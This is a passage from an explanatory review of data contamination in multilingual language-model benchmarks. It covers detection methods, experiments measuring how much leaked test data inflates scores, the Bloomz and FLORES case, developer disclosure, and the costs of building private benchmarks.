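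In eight of the 85 combinations of dataset and language, the decoys differed from the originals by less than 10%, and the audit treats those low scores as uninformative. Bad decoys can also inflate a score. If GPT-4.1 misspells words or changes the meaning, a model may reject the decoys as bad text and pick the original without remembering it. Low-resource languages are exposed to both errors, so adding a fixed amount to their scores can't correct for them.

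The wording of the question also affects the results, because DCQ tells the model which dataset the item supposedly comes from. The English parts of AfriMGSM and MGSM contain the same GSM8K items, so the team could change only the dataset name. Recognition shifted by 1 percentage point for Aya Expanse 8B and 23 points for Gemma 3, with an average shift of 9.7 points. The shifts largely cancelled out across models, so average recognition was 45.7% under one name and 44.0% under the other. Dataset averages are therefore steadier than results for one model, and a ten-point difference between two models on one dataset may not be meaningful.

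### The disagreement over FLORES

The order test flagged FLORES for all seven models in the 2024 report by Ahuja and colleagues, while STAMP flagged it in 1.2% of pairs in the 2026 audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues. The two studies tested mostly different models, but both included Llama 3.1 8B. Ahuja and colleagues found FLORES and PAWS-X contaminated in both its base and instruction-tuned versions. Uppadhyay and colleagues flagged the model in three of 204 languages on FLORES, fewer than expected by chance, and in one of four on PAWS-X.

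The audit attributes the split over FLORES to the methods measuring different things. It says the earlier work detects "surface-form overlap", while STAMP detects gaps caused by memorisation. That description doesn't fit the order test, which never compares a benchmark with training text. Like STAMP, the order test looks for memorisation, specifically of the order of a benchmark's items. A model that had memorised the order of items in the FLORES files would have learned some of the wording too, so it should tend to prefer the originals to rewordings.

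Exposure in only a few languages doesn't easily reconcile the results either. The sample Ahuja and colleagues used would contain only about 25 items from each of some 200 FLORES languages, so a leak confined to English would affect too few items to produce a consistent preference across the shards.

A simpler explanation for the split is a false alarm caused by item order. Neighbouring FLORES sentences often come from the same article. *Fleurs-SLU* (2025) describes how *Belebele*, a reading test in 122 languages, put FLORES sentences back together into 488 readable passages. The number of languages adds to the problem if the team left the items grouped by language, because nearly every FLORES shard would then contain several languages for shuffling to mix up, compared with less than a third of the XNLI shards.

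A false alarm isn't certain, because the audit's version of STAMP seems to lean towards clean results and could have missed real exposure. However, *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as its uncontaminated model and called it "reportedly clean" on FLORES. That label rests on the absence of any reported use of FLORES in the model's training, which is weak evidence when developers disclose so little, but the model's translations also showed few signs of memorised text. Only the order test flags Llama 3.1 on FLORES, and its flag is more likely to be a false alarm than a sign that the model was trained on the benchmark.

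## How much contamination raises scores, and what developers disclose

Exposure to a test does not always raise a model's score on it. To measure the effect, researchers need to know what the same model would have scored without the exposure, but developers usually release only one version. None of the 45 flags in the 2024 report therefore includes an estimate of how many points contamination added. Experimenters can get such an estimate by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training data included the test.

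### Adding translation tests to pre-training

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, tested how contamination affects machine translation scores. They trained two models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens of public text in English and eight other languages. They then resumed training from versions saved partway through, mixing in test sets from the 2023 WMT translation competition. They varied when in training they added the test data, how many copies they added (1, 10 or 100), and whether the model saw the source text, its translation or both together.

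The models were scored with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference translation. Contamination with paired source texts and translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by up to about 9. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much.

Some of that gain could reflect better translation, because test pairs are also good training examples. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues scored the same models on the 2024 WMT tests, which they had not added to the training data. The table gives the larger model's average gains when the 2023 tests were added late in training. These averages are calculated from their results for the five language pairs that appear in both years' tables (English into German, Russian, Ukrainian and Japanese, and Czech into Ukrainian). The differences are calculated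 from unrounded figures.

| Copies of the 2023 tests | Gain on the 2023 tests | Gain on the 2024 tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 2.9 | 10.9 |

With one copy, nearly all of the gain carried over to a test the model had never seen, and the small remainder could be noise because the team trained each version only once. With 100 copies, about four fifths of the gain came from memorization. So contamination with too few copies for the order test to detect may not have raised scores much. This is less certain for larger models, because the eight-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to a single copy than the smaller one.

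Training on only the source or only the translation had small and inconsistent effects on the score. This one-sided exposure seems to be the more common kind on the web. Before the experiment, Kocyigit and colleagues found about 10% of the test examples in their public training text and removed them from the tests. Most of these matched on one side only, and the few full pairs were generally simple sentences that are common online. Training on both sides as separate texts raised the score more than training on the translation alone, but less than training on the two together. A crawler that collects the FLORES sentences one language at a time would produce this separate exposure to both sides.

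Score inflation also depended on when the model saw the test data. A burst of test data raised scores by up to 60 points at first, but much of that gain faded with further training, so late exposure inflated the final score more than early exposure. Spreading the copies throughout training inflated it the most. This is the most realistic schedule, because developers normally shuffle their training data.

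To test contamination in languages where a model has almost no ability, the team added FLORES items in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba but left other text in those languages out of the training data. Even 100 copies had almost no effect. The larger model's score for translation into English went from 1.4 to 1.3 for Yoruba and from 1.5 to 1.8 for Wolof. In languages the models could already handle, inflation was larger for translation out of English, where scores had started lower. Weaker performance therefore leaves more room for inflation, but a model needs some ability in a language before contamination can raise its score.

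### Training in one language and testing in another

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, the earlier of two experiments on cross-lingual contamination, used three English benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science) and MathQA (maths word problems). The researchers had Llama 3 8B translate the test sets into Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. They trained a separate copy of each model on each translation, then tested it on the English original.

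| Model and benchmark | Before training | After training on English | After training on a translation, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 63.8% | 98.0% | 65.3% to 80.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC Challenge | 60.8% | 91.6% | 46.2% to 79.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MathQA | 42.0% | 97.8% | 81.7% to 95.1% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, MMLU | 60.1% | 97.9% | 62.0% to 77.5% |
| Qwen1.5 7B, ARC Challenge | 64.2% | 97.0% | 52.6% to 84.0% |
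| Qwen1.5 7B, MathQA | 39.0% | 95.6% | 77.0% to 90.4% |

Training on any of the translations raised the MMLU and MathQA scores. The MathQA gains were huge, probably in part because numerals look the same in all these languages. On ARC Challenge, half of the 14 trained models scored lower than before, which the researchers attributed to poor translations. On MMLU, training on European languages generally raised English scores more than training on Asian ones.

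The order test was almost useless for models trained on translations. It flagged one of the 42, while chance alone would produce about two flags at the researchers' 0.05 threshold. This is to be expected, since these models had never seen the English file.

This study tested whether exposure to translations of a test inflates scores on the English original, though Uppadhyay and colleagues describe it as showing the reverse. For XNLI or XCOPA, the main worry is that a model trained on the English source is then tested in Swahili, which the experiment doesn't measure. Transfer in that direction is plausible but may be weaker in languages the model handles poorly. A model that has memorised the dough item in English still has to process the Swahili question well enough to connect the two.

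The second experiment also examined how contamination carries over from another language into English. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small instruction-tuned models on a fixed set of English data plus increasing shares of the MMLU test in Arabic. They used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

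| Model | No Arabic items | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 57.7% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 28.4% |

English MMLU scores rose at every step for all four models, and two methods for identifying memorised English text mostly failed to detect the exposure. But the models that saw more Arabic items also had more training overall, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, and the team didn't hold back any test questions to separate the two effects. Some of the gain could come from practice at multiple-choice questions. Gemma's score rose from below the 25% expected from guessing to just above it, so it may have learned little more than how to answer in the right format. A comparison group trained on the same number of unrelated Arabic questions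 would have settled this.

The same procedure gave mixed results on XQuAD. Three models ended with higher scores than they started with, but Mistral's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.46 and then fell to 0.11 when the model was exposed to all the Arabic items. XQuAD questions come with the passage containing the answer, so memorizing the items helps less.

### Bloomz and FLORES

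Bloomz is a real example of contamination, because its developers included FLORES in its post-training data. Tan and colleagues tested the seven-billion-parameter version on 997 FLORES sentences in 15 languages. It scored roughly 40 to 90 BLEU when translating into eight of them, including English, French and Tamil. On two other collections, its scores for translating from English into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil were close to zero. A change of subject matter can lower a BLEU score, but could hardly cause a drop this large, so the FLORES scores for these three languages came almost entirely from memorization.

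The model had memorised the text on the target side. It scored above 10 BLEU when translating from both Ewe and Maori into a few other languages, even though it had not been trained on either, apparently because fragments of the source sentence were enough to retrieve a stored translation. Its scores into Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu were near zero despite training on those languages, which fits what Kocyigit and colleagues found for languages with little training data.

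Names were one possible trigger for recalling memorized translations. When Tan and colleagues replaced all the names in the source sentences, Bloomz's BLEU score fell by 10 to 20 points. But Llama 3.1, their uncontaminated model, also lost about 10 points, because a correct translation of the altered sentence no longer matches the reference. Memorization can therefore explain only part of Bloomz's drop.

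The team then trained Llama 3.1 on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had heavily memorised them. BLEU rose by up to 16 points even for pairs it had not trained on, such as Japanese to German. But COMET, a metric designed to compare meaning rather than wording, fell for every pair except those into Maori and Xhosa, because the model was reproducing more of the reference text but translating worse overall.

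### How closely deliberate exposure resembles a leak

Most of these experiments used far heavier exposure than a web crawl is likely to produce. In the cross-language study and the Llama 3.1 experiment, models were trained until they had memorised the tests. A crawler might collect a translated item a few times among billions of other texts, and later training would weaken whatever the model had retained. For this reason, Kocyigit and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning experiments exaggerate the effect of leaks in pre-training.

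Their own design most closely resembles a leak through web crawling, and in it a single copy of the test data raised scores little. But popular benchmarks circulate in many copies, and outsiders don't know how many a given model was trained on. Depending on that number, the error can be under one BLEU point or about 11.

Leaks through post-training are much closer to what the fine-tuning experiments did, because developers choose post-training data, format it as questions with answers and use it at the end of training. The example of Bloomz suggests that such leaks can produce large gains in practice.

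### What developers report

Developers could settle much of this because they have the training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. For each, they recorded whether the developer disclosed the mix of languages in the training data, reported any multilingual test, listed the languages tested, named a method for detecting contamination, and reported the results of using it.

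The audit found no contamination analysis in 20 of the 23 releases (87%). The other three, Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, all have open weights, and according to the audit they used techniques designed for English benchmarks. A search for matching English text would miss a benchmark item that leaked in translation.

Even the count of three may be too high. The audit lists Gemma's method as "quality reweighting", which usually means giving better documents more weight in training, and GPT-OSS's as "TroubleshootingBench", which is itself a benchmark. Neither is obviously a check for leaked test items.

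Open-weight releases averaged 2.47 out of five possible points, and closed ones averaged 0.75. Developers published no breakdown of training languages or contamination results for any of the eight closed models, and they listed the languages tested for only one. They reported no multilingual tests for about a third of all releases. The most widely used multilingual datasets, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appeared in only four reports.

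Developers may run checks without publishing them, so these figures measure what developers disclose rather than how careful they are. The distinction matters little to readers of the scores, who can't use an unpublished check to decide whether to trust a result in Swahili.

### Which languages have most to lose

Uppadhyay and colleagues argue that a leak does the most damage to a language whose only test is a translation. Translated tests are also most common for the languages with the fewest digital resources, where only about 20% of the test data is original to the language, compared with about 40% for the best-resourced languages.

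The training experiments qualify this argument. If a model barely knows a language, exposure to test data may not raise its score, as with Wolof and Yoruba. The languages most at risk are probably those that a model knows well enough to benefit from leaked test data but that have only one or two tests. A low score in a very poorly resourced language may be uninformative for other reasons, but memorization is unlikely to have inflated it much.

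### Building tests from scratch

Sitaram set out her remedies in a keynote at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on low-resource languages and cultures. She recommended building benchmarks separately for each language and culture, without using web data or existing benchmarks, and involving the people who will use the system. She advised against releasing a benchmark if important decisions depend on its results.

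Writing test items directly in the target language removes the risk that their English source has leaked. Avoiding web data reduces the risk that a model was trained on the questions before the test existed. A Hindi test compiled from online exam papers carries this second risk even though it needs no translation. Earlier training on the questions may have helped Gemma 3 in the recognition quiz on IndicParam.

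Her group's own example is Samiksha, a project with the data-work company Karya and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot on health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They first interviewed five Indian civil-society health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what a good answer needs. They used the interviews to prepare instructions for 15 paid workers, who wrote questions from their own experience and later rated three models' answers.

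The pilot produced about 800 questions. One worker asked whether someone with low blood pressure can fast for Shivratri, a Hindu festival. Another had seen a film in which the hero saves a mother and baby with a water birth, and asked if that was true. English benchmarks are unlikely to contain either question. There is also no answer key to leak, because people rate the answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy.

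That makes the test expensive to repeat. The workers earned 10 rupees for writing or adapting a question and 20 for an evaluation task. If each task covers one answer, writing 800 questions costs 8,000 rupees, and rating one new model's answers costs 16,000. With an answer key, a program could score the new model for almost nothing. A language model judge would also be cheaper, but according to Sitaram's slides, such judges' ratings agreed poorly with people's and were consistently too high.

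The raters were also a narrow group. All 15 were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 had been to university. The much larger full version, described by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues in *Samiksha*, covers 11 languages. It has 100,000 human evaluations and more than 20,000 data points, according to Sitaram's Microsoft Research profile.

### What private tests cost

A newly written test stays uncontaminated only until someone publishes it or sends it to a company's model. Sitaram and a group that included cryptographers had earlier proposed a way around this in *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024). *TRUCE* cites a survey estimating that 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by running evaluations through services that could reuse what users typed.

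The owner of a private test can run an open model on their own machines. If the model is closed, the two sides must either trust someone or use technology that hides the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the test's owner. Rajore and colleagues built a system for both cases and tried it with a small Hindi model on 5,010 IndicXNLI items. In their tests, an ordinary run took about 42 seconds. Using hardware that hides its contents even from the operator added less than a second, while a purely cryptographic method took about 17 hours and transferred some 76 terabytes of data. The hardware option is therefore practical, provided that both sides trust the hardware and the developer agrees to take part.

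Errors are harder to find in a private test. Outsiders could relabel samples of XNLI because anyone can download it. For private tests, Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor inspect 100 items chosen at random. If all 100 are sound, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of all the items are, because a worse test would pass less than 0.6% of the time. But for a test the size of the Samiksha pilot, inspecting 100 items would reveal an eighth of the questions.

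Private tests also make results harder to replicate. Other researchers need the owner's agreement to rerun the test on a new model or examine the questions a model got wrong, and the owner may lose funding or interest. Rajore and colleagues concede that private datasets may raise barriers to access. These barriers would most affect small teams building models for languages with few tests, who need a way to measure their progress.

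A benchmark's makers could limit these drawbacks by splitting it at random, publishing one part and keeping the other private. Researchers could study and reuse the public part, and the makers could use the private part to check whether the public scores still held. Because the split is random, a model that had seen neither part should score about the same on both. If a model scored ten points higher on the public part in Swahili, and the parts were large enough to rule out chance, the gap would directly estimate how much exposure had raised its Swahili score.
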